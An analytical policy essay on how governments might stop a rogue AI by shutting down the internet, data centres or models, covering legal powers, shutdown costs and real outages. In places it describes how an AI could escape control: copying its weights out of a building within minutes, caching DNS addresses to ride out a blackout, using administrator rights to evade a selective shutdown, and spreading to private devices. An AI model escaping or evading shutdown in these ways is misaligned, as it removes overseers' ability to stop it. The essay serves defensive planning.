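*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND in November, examines whether the United States could shut down the internet everywhere. It defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways their developers or users did not intend. A rogue AI is the system responsible for such an event. Vermeer considers only the most extreme cases, in which the AI has spread or is likely to spread around the world, and officials have determined that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government.

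He chose options that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out quickly and alone. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, so he does not test whether they would work better against the same AI. He does say that if officials could identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centres might be better than using the most destructive of his options.

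A global internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and from coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer looks at three ways to shut the internet down.

The first method is to withdraw routes worldwide. A small group of backbone companies, known as Tier 1 networks, can reach the entire internet through free agreements with one another. If they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly everything would become unreachable. For this to work, the US government would have to gain control of almost all of these companies simultaneously, although no official list of them exists and most are probably based abroad. The companies would have to act before monitoring systems detected and reversed the change. The AI would also have to be unable to send large amounts of data through smaller networks, a condition Vermeer thinks may be unrealistic for a highly capable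 system.

To open a new path, however, an AI would have to control routers in every network along the way or persuade their owners to help, and the shutdown would have made many of those routers harder to reach. Existing direct links between companies seem a bigger weakness, since they would keep working without any effort from the AI.

The second way is to disable the root servers at the top of the domain name system. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which is why Vermeer calls this perhaps the more tractable option. Other servers keep copies of the root servers' data, so most lookups would start failing only after about a day. An AI could save the addresses it needed before then, so the shutdown might affect it very little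 even though people would lose most of the web.

The third way is to cut physical connections. The world has more than 1,500 active internet exchanges, by one count, and more than 600 undersea cables in service or planned. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to disconnect them all quickly enough to be useful, because thousands of people would have to pull cables at hundreds of sites. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would carry some of the rest.

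Slowing the internet down would still hinder an AI that was trying to spread. A terabyte of weights can leave a data centre within minutes, but would take about 22 hours over a satellite link at 100 megabits per second. Slowing the internet would do much less to prevent coordination, because one copy of the AI can send another its instructions in a few kilobytes.

Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. Every copy would keep running on its own machine or inside its own building, and people would have to find and delete the copies without using the internet. Vermeer adds that industrial control systems, finance, public safety and military functions all depend on the network, so a shutdown without preparation would cause massive economic harm.

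Vermeer's other two options also have drawbacks. One is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. He estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations, that buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, and that other nuclear powers could mistake the attack for a first strike. The other is to release AI tools against the rogue AI. Programs that he calls "digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power that the AI needs, while "hunter/killer" AI would track down its copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work, but they are speculative, and a hunter kept under tight control might be too constrained to win.

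He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, which makes preventing a crisis very important, and that governments should plan and coordinate before one happens. Such coordination partly answers the objection that he made the problem too hard by having the United States act alone. With agreements in place, allied governments could give orders to their own backbone companies and exchanges, though this would not stop copies already running.

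Officials who played through a similar crisis also preferred narrower measures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran in 2025, in which current and former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players learned a week later that AI agents had caused it. In all four exercises, they doubted that the United States could shut down such systems on a wide scale and asked for ways to stop the riskiest ones. They thought it was worth isolating data centres that might be compromised, whoever was behind the attack. The exercises were two-hour discussions, so they show what experienced people would want to try but are not evidence that it would work.

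### The wartime power in American law

The president had power over radio before the First World War. During the war, Congress also gave the president temporary authority to take over wire and radio systems. The Communications Act of 1934 carried the older radio power, with some changes, into what is now section 706. Congress extended that power to wire communication in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. The text in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications* sets different conditions for radio and wire.

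The president may close any radio station if that seems necessary for national security or defence, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency", or a need to preserve American neutrality. The president may close any facility for wire communication only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States". The power over wire ends six months after the war or threat does, or sooner if both houses of Congress pass a resolution to end it. Congress may no longer be able to end it that way, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions by a resolution that the president has no chance to veto.

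Mobile phone networks use radio, and internet cables would probably count as wire communication. In an emergency caused by an AI system, the president could therefore close mobile networks fairly easily but would need at least a threat of war to close the cables, which carry most of the traffic. If officials suspected a foreign state, as some players in the RAND exercises did at first, they could easily meet that condition. If they knew that a company's own model had escaped, a lawyer could reasonably argue that nobody was threatening war. The section would also be a poor basis for closing a data centre, because a server running a model, unlike a router, is not plainly communications equipment.

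JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary by the telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce, treats the whole power as available in any national emergency, but this is true only of the power over radio. It also states that no president has ever invoked the power. This appears to be wrong, because the official notes to the section list Franklin Roosevelt's order of 10 December 1941 on the use and control of radio stations. Joyce is right that the Act leaves "war" and "national emergency" undefined, which gives a president wide discretion. No president is known to have used the section to close any part of the internet.

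### The "internet kill switch" dispute of 2010

In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed S. 3480, a cyber security bill that included emergency powers over critical infrastructure. Critics called it an internet kill switch. CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010) reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, worried that the powers would "include authority to shut down or limit Internet traffic on private systems". Part of the suspicion came from an earlier proposal by Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe, which would have explicitly let the government order certain networks or websites to be disconnected.

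The sponsors replied that the president already had a kill switch. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010) described section 706 as "nearly unchecked authority" and argued that a more precise law would make a president far less likely to use that authority. The Department of Homeland Security had just testified that the president would rely on section 706, among other powers, in a cyberattack. But the bill's emergency section did not repeal or narrow section 706, so a president would have had both powers.

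The text of the bill partly supports each side. In the version that the U.S. Senate printed in December 2010, the president could declare a national cyber emergency if somebody was exploiting a cyber risk, or was about to, in a way that threatened critical infrastructure. Officials could then order the least disruptive emergency measures feasible. They could not take control of the infrastructure, and they could restrict communications that merely passed through it only if they determined that no other measure would work. The critics were therefore right that the bill allowed limits on general internet traffic, but it allowed them only as a last resort and did not create a single switch for the whole internet.

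The sponsors also said the measures could last at most 120 days without a vote in Congress. The December text allows an initial 30 days, an extension of 30 days and "not more than 3 additional 30-day periods", which could be read as 150 days.

The committee had approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on 24 June, but it never became law. Lieberman and Collins introduced another version in February 2011, three weeks after Egypt's shutdown, and added a sentence denying the government any authority to shut down the internet. That bill failed too. In September 2020 Senator Rand Paul and a bipartisan group proposed amending section 706, which some people interpret as an internet kill switch, according to Gigafact. Congress did not pass that proposal either.

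### The British power over networks

Britain has a simpler power that does not depend on war. Under section 132 of the *Communications Act 2003*, the Secretary of State may direct Ofcom to suspend or restrict a provider's right to run its networks, services or related facilities. The minister must have reasonable grounds for believing that this is necessary to protect the public from a threat to public safety or public health, or in the interests of national security. Ofcom must comply, and a provider that ignores the suspension or restriction commits an offence under section 133.

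An AI system attacking hospitals or the power grid would easily meet this test. There are few safeguards. A direction lasts indefinitely unless it provides otherwise, the provider can object only after receiving it, and section 132 does not require the minister to tell Parliament. Ofcom can make the provider compensate its customers for their losses, even though the provider may not have caused the emergency.

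Each direction applies to one provider, so disconnecting Britain would take many of them. Because a direction can restrict particular services and is not limited to public networks, a minister could probably also use section 132 to make the carriers that serve one data centre cut it off. But the machines inside would keep running, so section 132 would not give ministers the shutdown power that Lord Clement-Jones wants them to have.

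| Power | What allows its use | What the government can do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706, radio (US) | A proclaimed war, threat of war or national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality | Close or take over radio stations | As long as the president sees fit |
| Section 706, wire (US) | A proclaimed war or threat of war | Close or take over wire facilities | Until six months after the war or threat ends |
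| S. 3480 (US, 2010, not enacted) | A cyberattack on critical infrastructure, under way or imminent | Order the least disruptive measures that are feasible | 30 days, with limited extensions |
| Section 132 (Britain) | A threat to public safety or health, or national security | Suspend or restrict a provider's networks and services | Indefinitely, unless the direction sets a limit |

### What the shutdowns of 2025 and 2026 did

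No government is known to have shut down the internet to stop an AI system, so the available evidence comes from shutdowns that governments imposed during wars, protests and elections. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) counts 313 of them in 52 countries in 2025, more than in any earlier year since the campaign group began counting in 2016. Myanmar had 95 and India had 65. The total includes blocks on single platforms as well as complete blackouts. It leaves out most of the disruptions in Russia, where the group had so far catalogued only 20 of the hundreds or thousands it believes the government imposed.

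Shutdowns often last much longer than an AI emergency would probably require. At the start of 2026, 75 shutdowns from 2025 were still in force across 33 countries. Uganda's shutdown around its January 2026 election was shorter, at 101 hours. Iran's government restricted access during protests in January, then cut off nearly everyone after the United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February. That second blackout lasted 88 days, according to *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026).

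Service returned gradually. On 27 May, the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) reported that the monitoring group NetBlocks put connectivity at about 86% of its earlier level, but that Kentik, another monitoring firm, put traffic at only about 40%. Devices could connect again well before people and businesses resumed their normal use.

Two estimates of the cost of internet shutdowns differ by a factor of nearly 240. Top10VPN's *Government Internet Shutdowns Cost $19.7B in 2025* (2026) covers 28 countries and attributes $11.9 billion of the total to Russia. Top10VPN reviews VPN services, which people buy to get round blocks, so it benefits from attention to the subject. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* page, from early 2026, estimated losses of about $83 million over the previous 12 months.

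The two organisations count different things. Top10VPN includes social media blocks, which make up almost half of the outage hours it counts, and recorded 212 outages in 28 countries, while the Internet Society tracked 96 shutdowns in 14. To estimate losses, Top10VPN uses NetBlocks' COST tool, which estimates how much of a country's economy depends on the internet and treats that output as lost for the whole outage. The Internet Society's calculator instead estimates statistically how past shutdowns have affected GDP.

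Uganda's shutdown is an example of the first method. Top10VPN put the loss at $3.8 million a day. The shutdown lasted 101 hours, or 4.2 days, which gives the $16 million that Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* reported. The calculation assumes the same loss every day. On the first day, many businesses may only postpone their sales. After two months, some have closed for good, while others have found ways to manage without a connection.

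The Internet Society's method probably underestimates the cost of a shutdown in a rich country. It estimates that a one-day shutdown would cost Italy close to $5 million, less than a thousandth of the country's daily output. That is hard to believe for an economy that relies on card payments and online orders.

For Iran, the estimates are closer together. NetBlocks calculated a loss of about $1.8 billion over the first 48 days, or about $38 million a day, according to Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 48 days, NetBlocks cites $1.8 billion economic hit* (2026). Top10VPN's figure for January was $37.4 million a day, but it comes from the same tool, so it isn't independent confirmation. Radio Slobodna Evropa reported that Afshin Kolahi of Iran's chamber of commerce put direct losses at $30–40 million a day and indirect losses at $70–80 million. Over 88 days, the direct losses alone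 would be roughly $3 billion. Kolahi also said that 300,000 to 500,000 workers at small businesses that depend on the internet were at risk of losing their jobs.

An internet shutdown can also disrupt payments and medical care. When the Taliban cut Afghanistan off for about two days from 29 September 2025, the UN mission reported disruption to banking, remittances and flights, and more limited access to medical care. Phone service also failed because much of it ran over the same fibre network, and without it people can't call an ambulance. In Iran too, phone lines went down at times, and the price of mobile data in Tehran rose as high as $7.50 per gigabyte, about 100 times the usual price.

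Access Now lists emergency services among what people lose in a shutdown, but gives no count of failed calls or deaths. Such a count would be difficult, since a blackout also stops people from reporting what happened, and many of the worst cases coincided with violence. In Tanzania, security forces shot protesters during a five-day blackout around the October 2025 election, and it would be hard to tell which deaths a working phone might have prevented. In Myanmar, a humanitarian worker near the town of Tamu told Access Now that people there run for underground shelters as soon as their phones lose connection, because an airstrike usually follows.

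## The harm done by narrow and by broad cut-offs

Disconnecting a country takes the internet away from millions of people to reach one AI system, so a government would normally prefer something more precise. Alex Sobel, the MP who proposed NC12, argued for a data-centre switch to fellow MPs on 2 June 2026. According to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he wanted it as a last resort against AI-driven cyber-attacks and superintelligent AI that uses British data centres. Ministers could use it when something had gone wrong, or when they had enough evidence that it would.

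The full argument for switching off data centres instead of the internet has five premises:

1. A dangerous AI system depends on facilities that the authorities can find.
2. Switching those facilities off stops the system, while cutting the network leaves it computing.
3. Switching them off harms fewer bystanders.
4. One owner can act quickly.
5. Officials are more likely to use a measure in time if it costs less.

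The conclusion is that governments should prepare to shut down data centres, and not the internet, in an AI emergency.

The argument fails if the first premise is false, because officials can't switch off a building they can't find, and switching off one building doesn't stop copies running elsewhere. Even if they have found the right building, the other four premises still need evidence.

### Stopping the machines or cutting their connections

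Computers can keep working long after the services around them fail. On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia lost the address record for DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services use. Amazon's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* states that servers already running stayed healthy throughout, although customers had trouble starting new ones for about fourteen hours. A model loaded on one of those servers could have kept computing if it didn't need the database. It would have had trouble renting more machines there, so a failure of this kind can slow an AI system's spread without stopping it.

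The claim that an AI keeps running after its network is cut is correct, but this matters mainly if the AI is still training or can do harm inside its own building. Complete isolation would stop an attack on a power company as surely as switching off the machines.

### What failed when single sites went down

The closest parallel to a deliberate shutdown of a whole data centre is a fire in South Korea. On 26 September 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which hosts government computer systems. Workers were moving the batteries to the basement, away from the servers, to make the centre safer. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan from the country's national AI strategy committee, reports that all 709 systems in the building stopped.

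The fire directly damaged only 96 systems, Sakshi Post reported. Officials switched off the rest because the fire had disabled the cooling and the servers might overheat. Sakshi Post's *South Korea* reports that, among other effects, the mobile identity system stopped, Korea Post's customers could not transfer money or pay with its debit cards, and the emergency rescue service lost the function that locates callers.

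Turning everything back on took far longer than turning it off. Staff began restarting systems two days after the fire, but by 7 October they had restored only about a quarter. They finished the last of the 709 on 30 December, after 95 days. Part of the delay was due to dust from the fire, which a clean shutdown would not cause. The centre was also badly prepared. It ran no system at two sites at once, and in 2024 it had refused a tenant's request for a backup of a top-priority system until the government settled its policy. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports the state auditor's finding that staff began with the most badly damaged rooms instead of the most important services. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to return.

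The auditor commissioned an estimate of the total damage, which came to 351.1 billion won (about $261 million at the exchange rate in The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026)). This is nearly six times the centre's own estimate of 59.7 billion won. The larger figure includes social costs.

A fire at a commercial data centre in the Netherlands gives a better idea of what a shutdown does to a mixed group of tenants. It started on 7 May 2026 in the technical area of NorthC's building in Almere. The fire appeared to be confined to one compartment, but the fire brigade ordered NorthC to cut all power. Techzine's *Fire at Dutch data center has many unintended consequences* describes trouble at GP clinics, the Chamber of Commerce and a medical billing company. Utrecht University closed the next day because its access cards and network had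 failed. Bus drivers in the province could not use their emergency buttons, though they could still phone the emergency number. NorthC hoped to restore power within 72 hours, but parts arrived late and it took six days, according to Techzine's *Dutch data center reboots following fire a week ago*.

The hospital in Almere carried on as normal because it used several data centres. Hospitals that depend on one site do worse when it fails. ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026) reports that a Portsmouth hospital postponed some appointments and procedures in June 2026 when cooling failed in its on-site data centre. It also describes a 2022 failure in London that cost £1.4 million, took six weeks to repair and caused more than 100 delays in care. In these cases, the harm depended more on whether tenants could run their systems elsewhere than on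 how many tenants the building had.

Amazon's outage was much larger and lasted about fourteen and a half hours, most of them after engineers had fixed the original fault. Two copies of a program that updates address records had interfered with each other and left the database's record empty. Customers could reach the database again within three hours, but the software that manages Amazon's physical servers relied on the same database and had by then lost track of many of them. When it tried to register them all again, the requests timed out faster than it could complete them, and engineers had no established procedure for this. Once they had cleared that queue, another built up in the system that gives new servers their network settings. Automatic health checks then removed working equipment from service because its settings had not arrived yet.

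CBS News reported 11 million complaints about the AWS outage to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages. About 70,000 organisations lost some service, according to a CyberCube analysis in Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025). Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimated American companies' losses at $500–650 million. Parametrix sells insurance against cloud failures, so it has some interest in a large figure.

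### What one day would cost

The figures below are all for a one-day cut-off without warning in the United States, with a population of 340 million, so that narrow and broad cut-offs can be compared fairly.

In the narrowest case, the cut-off affects one site that draws 100 MW and runs only AI, with 80 MW reaching the servers. If each server has eight chips and draws 14 kW, the site holds about 46,000 chips. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $2.2 million a day. Customers would lose more than that because their own work would stop too. If they lost ten times as much, the loss would be $22 million a day. The multiplier of ten is a guess, but even the lowest estimate for an internet shutdown is 36 times higher than this result.

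The second case is a large cloud region. Amazon's outage lasted from 2:48 a.m. to 5:20 p.m. Eastern time, which covers most of a working day, so the Parametrix estimate needs no scaling.

Researchers have measured the cost of internet shutdowns in several ways, which give very different answers for the whole country:

- Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity*, from 2016, estimated $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people in a highly connected country.
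- NetBlocks' tool put a one-day American shutdown at $7.3 billion in 2019, according to Statista's *Internet Shutdowns Have Massive Economic Consequences*.
- Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024), in *Net Loss*, compared 92 countries over time and found that each extra day of shutdown went with a loss of $86.58 per person.

| What stops for one day | Estimated cost in the United States | Basis |
|---|---|---|
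| A 100 MW site used only for AI | $22 million | Ten times the rental price of its chips |
| One large cloud region | $500–650 million | Parametrix, for the Amazon outage |
| The public internet, low estimate | $0.8 billion | Deloitte's rate for 340 million people |
| The public internet, middle estimate | $7.3 billion | NetBlocks' tool, in 2019 |
| The public internet, high estimate | $29 billion | Tagat and colleagues' rate for 340 million people |

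The low estimate is hard to believe. An internet shutdown would cut the public off from every cloud region and everything else online, yet Deloitte's rate implies that losing one Amazon region would cost 60% to 80% as much. Deloitte also expressed its result as at least 1.9% of a day's output, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*. With American output at about $31 trillion a year, that is $1.6 billion a day, which still looks low now that so much more of the economy is online.

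The high estimate of $87 per person per day is probably too large. Many people in poor countries produce less than that in a week, so a one-day blackout could hardly destroy that much by itself. Governments often impose shutdowns during wars and coups, so some of the measured loss may come from the wars and coups themselves. In the United States, $87 is about a third of a person's daily output. A shutdown could cause that loss if card payments, logistics and offices all stopped, but the true loss would probably be smaller because people would catch up on some of the work later.

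On the middle estimate, losing the internet costs about 330 times as much as losing the AI site and 11 to 15 times as much as losing the cloud region. Closing the site for nineteen days, as long as two of Anthropic's models were unavailable in June 2026, would cost about $420 million, far less than a single day without the internet.

The Korean fire is a reason not to take this for granted. At Deloitte's rate, a day without the internet would cost South Korea, with its 52 million people, $123 million, less than half the cost of losing one government building. NetBlocks' American figure was roughly an eighth of the day's output. The same share of Korean output, which is about $1.9 trillion a year, would be about $650 million, two and a half times the cost of the fire. The fire's total includes burned equipment and lost data, so it is an upper limit on the cost of a shutdown alone. Even so,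 a government that closed a building full of unique public records for weeks might do as much damage as a short national internet shutdown.

Measuring harm in money also leaves some of it out. A patient whose hospital loses its records can often go to another hospital, if that one still works and the ambulance crew can phone ahead. In a national shutdown, every hospital has the same problem at once, and the engineers trying to fix things lose the online tools and contacts they would normally use. The evidence supports the claim that narrow cut-offs harm fewer bystanders than broad ones for almost any site that mainly runs AI, and for most shared sites, as long as the closure is short.

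### Whether one owner can act quickly

In Almere, firefighters at the scene of a visible fire ordered a full power cut and the operator obeyed. Supporters of a data-centre switch have the same thing in mind, with an outside authority giving an order that the operator obeys. But nobody disputes firefighters' authority at a fire, and American officials facing a rogue AI would have no such standing. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the companies involved would not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to seek a shutdown through the courts.

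A willing owner can be slow as well. The Korean fire started at about 8:15 p.m. Staff cut the power to the burning room at 11:02 p.m., nearly three hours later, and began shutting down the rest of the building at 2:50 a.m., which took another three and a half hours. They were trying to protect data and might have been less careful in an AI emergency. But a terabyte of weights can leave a building in minutes, so a shutdown on that schedule would give a capable system time to copy its weights out several times.

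The national AI strategy committee also found that the National Information Resources Service ran the centre's machines, while each ministry ran its own services on them and no one had overall charge of a crisis, so the centre had a single owner only in a limited sense. A cloud provider that runs its own AI models in its own building comes closest to the single owner that the argument assumes. A colocation landlord with fifty tenants is much further from it, but would still be easier to deal with than the many companies involved in a national internet shutdown. It is doubtful, though, that having fewer parties to deal with would make a shutdown fast.

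### Whether officials use a cheaper measure sooner

A simple calculation supports the idea that officials will act earlier if a shutdown costs less. Suppose an attack, if real, will do $10 billion of damage, and a shutdown is certain to stop it. An official who weighs only the money should act as soon as the probability that the attack is real, multiplied by $10 billion, exceeds the cost of the shutdown.

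| Measure | Cost | Probability at which it becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Close the AI site | $22 million | 0.22% |
| Close the cloud region | $650 million | 6.5% |
| Shut down the internet | $7.3 billion | 73% |

Evidence usually builds up over hours or days, so the estimated probability of an attack passes 0.22% long before it reaches 73%. If the shutdown has only a 60% chance of working, the official needs stronger evidence in every case, and an internet shutdown would be expected to do more harm than it prevents even if the attack were certain.

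The calculation assumes that the person deciding counts everybody's losses equally, but people mostly count their own. The Korean centre's manual required staff to cut the power to the computer room and lay out waterproof sheets before firefighters arrived. They did neither, and asked the firefighters not to use water, because they were worried about the equipment. The fire brigade in Almere, which had no servers to lose, shut off the whole building. Governments that impose internet blackouts during protests also seem undeterred by the losses, which fall mainly on other people. OpenAI could have stopped its test in June 2026 with very little loss, but let it run.

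That a measure does little harm is weak evidence about when anyone will use it. It is more likely to come in time if the person who can order it doesn't own the machines and has a duty to act.

### The objections to narrow cut-offs

An official who followed the calculation would close an AI site more than 450 times for every real attack. That might be acceptable for a site with no other tenants, where each closure does little harm. It would be intolerable for a building that also serves clinics and banks, and the official may not know which kind of building it is. The Dutch and Korean outages show that people who had never heard of a data centre could lose their bank transfers or the emergency button on a bus. This is the best objection to closing buildings, because the harm depends on who the tenants are, and we can't tell that from the word "narrow".

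Firms also use AI in ordinary work, so shutting down even a site that runs only AI would affect firms uninvolved in the emergency. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that if a model suddenly disappeared, the workflows that depend on it "could be disrupted overnight". Darren Guccione of Keeper Security said small companies are the most exposed because they tend to rely on the same few models. The Indian Express mentions the risk of an abrupt AI shutdown disrupting power grids and finance, which are closely connected. It is less clear how often AI controls anything essential in those industries. A bank can have staff take over from a model that answers customers' questions, but if the model approves payments, the bank may have to stop them.

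If one company's model is shut down, its customers can switch to another company's, as Anthropic's customers could switch to OpenAI or Google in June 2026. But an agent that was using many providers' models might give a government reason to shut them all down at once, leaving customers without that alternative.

Repeated closures can also do damage out of proportion to their number. Suppose a model runs in twenty equal buildings, each at 85% of capacity, and the work of any closed building moves to the others.

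| Buildings closed | Load on each remaining building |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85% |
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 94% |
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 106% |

Users would hardly notice the first two closures, but the fourth would overload every remaining building, so an official who judged the harm of the next closure by the harm of the last could badly underestimate it. Amazon's outage shows that failures can also spread through shared software. A fault in northern Virginia left customers in all of Amazon's regions unable to run some database queries for about an hour and a half, because those queries relied on a program that looked up user groups there. Closing a data centre that other regions depend on in this way would do much more harm than its size suggests.

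### Ways to reduce the harm

Officials could stop only the AI workloads and leave the rest of the building running, an option that both British clauses include. Operators can confine an outage to part of a site. When fire broke out at a shared data centre in Delhi on 5 June 2026, the operator said that it affected one data hall and that the others kept working, according to Business Standard's *Tata Delhi data centre fire sparks data loss fears; Google Cloud disrupted*. Even so, one customer feared that it had lost more than 20 years of records, and another, an internet provider, estimated its losses at $2 million. The fire destroyed their equipment, which a power cut would not normally do.

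To stop only some workloads, the operator must know which machines are running the dangerous system and be able to trust the software that controls them. An agent with administrator rights could evade the command or move to another tenant's machines. Selective shutdown therefore works well against a misbehaving customer but poorly against a system that has broken into the data centre's controls.

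Another option is to fall back to an earlier model, which H.R. 9917 lists among the measures that American regulators would have to consider. This works if the earlier model is in a different building, has spare capacity and does not share the fault, none of which is guaranteed. OpenAI, for example, had to stop models derived from its escaped prototype as well as the prototype itself. Customers also adapt their software to the current model, and an older one may make mistakes that nobody has tested for. Guccione recommends that firms list the models that their important processes depend on, and Barlet advises them to avoid relying on one supplier. A simpler precaution is a tested way for firms to shut down their own AI agents in real time, but 79% of the 459 security and compliance professionals whom the company Kiteworks surveyed in 2026 had none.

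Operators could also keep AI clusters in separate buildings. This would mostly affect inference, because the largest training clusters already fill their own sites. It would make the hardest decision, whether to cut off a hospital along with the AI, much easier. It would also cost more, because companies often want a model close to the data it works on and because small clusters fit into halls that already have power. Separate buildings would not protect a hospital that uses the AI, for example to read scans.

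Backup sites for the bystanders would help whatever caused the shutdown. South Korea now plans to run its 76 most important systems at two sites at once, so that staff can restore them within an hour, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* reported in October 2026. Under the strategy committee's plan, running 13 systems at two sites would cost 212 billion won, about $12 million each. Copying the stored data of another 121 would cost 94 billion won, roughly $600,000 each, but would leave them offline for longer. Together, the two programmes would cost less than the damage from the fire.

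Backups also need testing. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state company that runs the country's reactors, cuts all the power to its headquarters without warning to check that its second site takes over. According to the plan, such drills interrupt service, so whether they happen depends on the determination of the person in charge.

### The least disruptive measure that will work

Supporters of narrow and of broad cut-offs mostly accept the same rule, which is to choose the least disruptive measure that will stop the emergency. The 2010 American cyber security bill included this rule as the "least disruptive" feasible measure, and Feldgoise and colleagues build their advice to policymakers around it, adding that a larger incident may justify broader and more disruptive action. The Internet Society draws a stricter conclusion from the related idea of proportionality in human rights law,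 quoting a 2011 United Nations report that cutting people off from the internet is disproportionate whatever the justification. Few governments would accept an absolute ban if an AI system were attacking hospitals, but under the report's reasoning they would still have to show that a smaller measure had failed or was bound to fail.

The two sides disagree over the words "that will work". Thinh Nguyen, a law professor, thinks only an internet shutdown could guarantee that an agent stops, because he believes every smaller measure leaves it a way out. He can therefore apply the rule and choose to shut down the internet, while someone who thinks the agent is confined to one building can apply the same rule and shut down only that building. They disagree about where the system is and what it can do, so arguing about the value of free communication or the harm done by outages will not settle the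 matter. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut the power in a middle range of cases, when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that somebody has identified.

An official who applies the rule has to know where the system is running, who can stop it, and how anyone will check that it has stopped. The choice depends just as much on how fast the damage is growing, which limits how long the official can spend on narrow measures, and on which bystanders can carry on elsewhere.

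Whether officials should try a narrow cut-off first depends partly on how fast the attack is doing damage. Suppose that closing one AI site costs $22 million, has a 60% chance of stopping an attack, and takes an hour to carry out and check. If it fails, officials will close a whole cloud region at a cost of $650 million. Trying the site first has a 60% chance of avoiding that larger cost, which saves $390 million on average. It costs $22 million plus the damage the attack does during the hour. Officials should therefore start with the site unless the attack is doing more than about $370 million of damage an hour. If the next step were an internet shutdown at $7.3 billion, the limit would be nearly $4.4 billion an hour. A threat to lives would lower both limits, and a measure that officials can take at the same time, such as isolating the building, would raise them.

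The official will have poor figures to work with. Eight days after Amazon's outage, CyberCube's estimate of what insurers would pay still ran from $38 million to $581 million, a fifteenfold range. The Korean centre was wrong about its own losses by a factor of nearly six. Errors of that size would not change the choice between shutting down one AI site and shutting down the national internet, because the harms differ by a factor of hundreds. They could easily reverse the choice between closing a shared building and withdrawing a popular model, so for that decision the official needs a list of the building's tenants and their backups before the emergency begins.

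## Which emergencies a data-centre shutdown would stop

Switching off data centres can stop a dangerous AI system only if the authorities can find the facilities it depends on. Every AI system needs chips, electricity and somewhere to keep them, but whether the authorities can find that place depends on how much hardware the system needs and who is running it.

### How much hardware a capable model needs

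Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A dangerous system could therefore run in many more places than could have trained it, and those places would tend to be smaller and harder to notice.

Nobody has a reliable count of those sites. Nvidia alone has sold several million recent AI chips, and each million is enough for 125,000 eight-chip servers that can each hold a trillion-weight model. Each server can handle many requests at once. If one server can keep 50 agents working, which is only a guess, the 1,200 agents on the message board in July 2026 would have needed 24 servers. At 14 kW each, those would draw about 340 kW, roughly as much as a large supermarket, so their electricity use would not stand out.

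A site of that size would also fall below the 1 MW threshold for third-party data centres in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, told the Bill's committee in February that smaller sites would come partly under its rules for critical suppliers if essential services depended on them, according to Parallel Parliament. Those rules would not cover a small hall of AI chips that no essential service depended on.

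Users often compress open-weight models by storing each weight in about half a byte, which reduces the memory they need. In 2025 hobbyists ran DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, on a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory, though slowly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released that August, fits on a single data-centre chip. A private machine can therefore run a useful model, but not hundreds of agents at once. An attacker who needs speed would have to use AI servers, and renting them creates contracts, payments and network traffic that investigators can trace.

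The trail may go cold quickly. Colgan and colleagues write that some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device.

### Six emergencies compared

The table gives the likely result of each kind of shutdown in six emergencies, assuming that responders know what is happening and that whoever receives the order obeys it.

| Emergency | Model-level shutdown | Data-centre shutdown | Internet shutdown |
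|---|---|---|---|
| A model misbehaves inside its developer's cluster | Stops it, if the developer's controls still work | Stops it, if no copy has left | Protects outsiders, but the model keeps running |
| A criminal uses a commercial model | Stops the criminal and every other customer | Does almost nothing, because other sites take over | Stops the criminal only if the blackout covers the right place |
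| The Brown report's agent runs on leased machines | Fails, because the developer has no control | Stops it, if no copy has left | Cuts it off from its victims, as isolating one building would |
| An AI attacks a country from servers abroad | Works if the foreign developer helps | Works only if the foreign country closes the site | Keeps out most of the attack, at great cost |
| Open-weight copies run on thousands of private machines | Does nothing | Misses most of the copies | Slows their spread, but they keep running |
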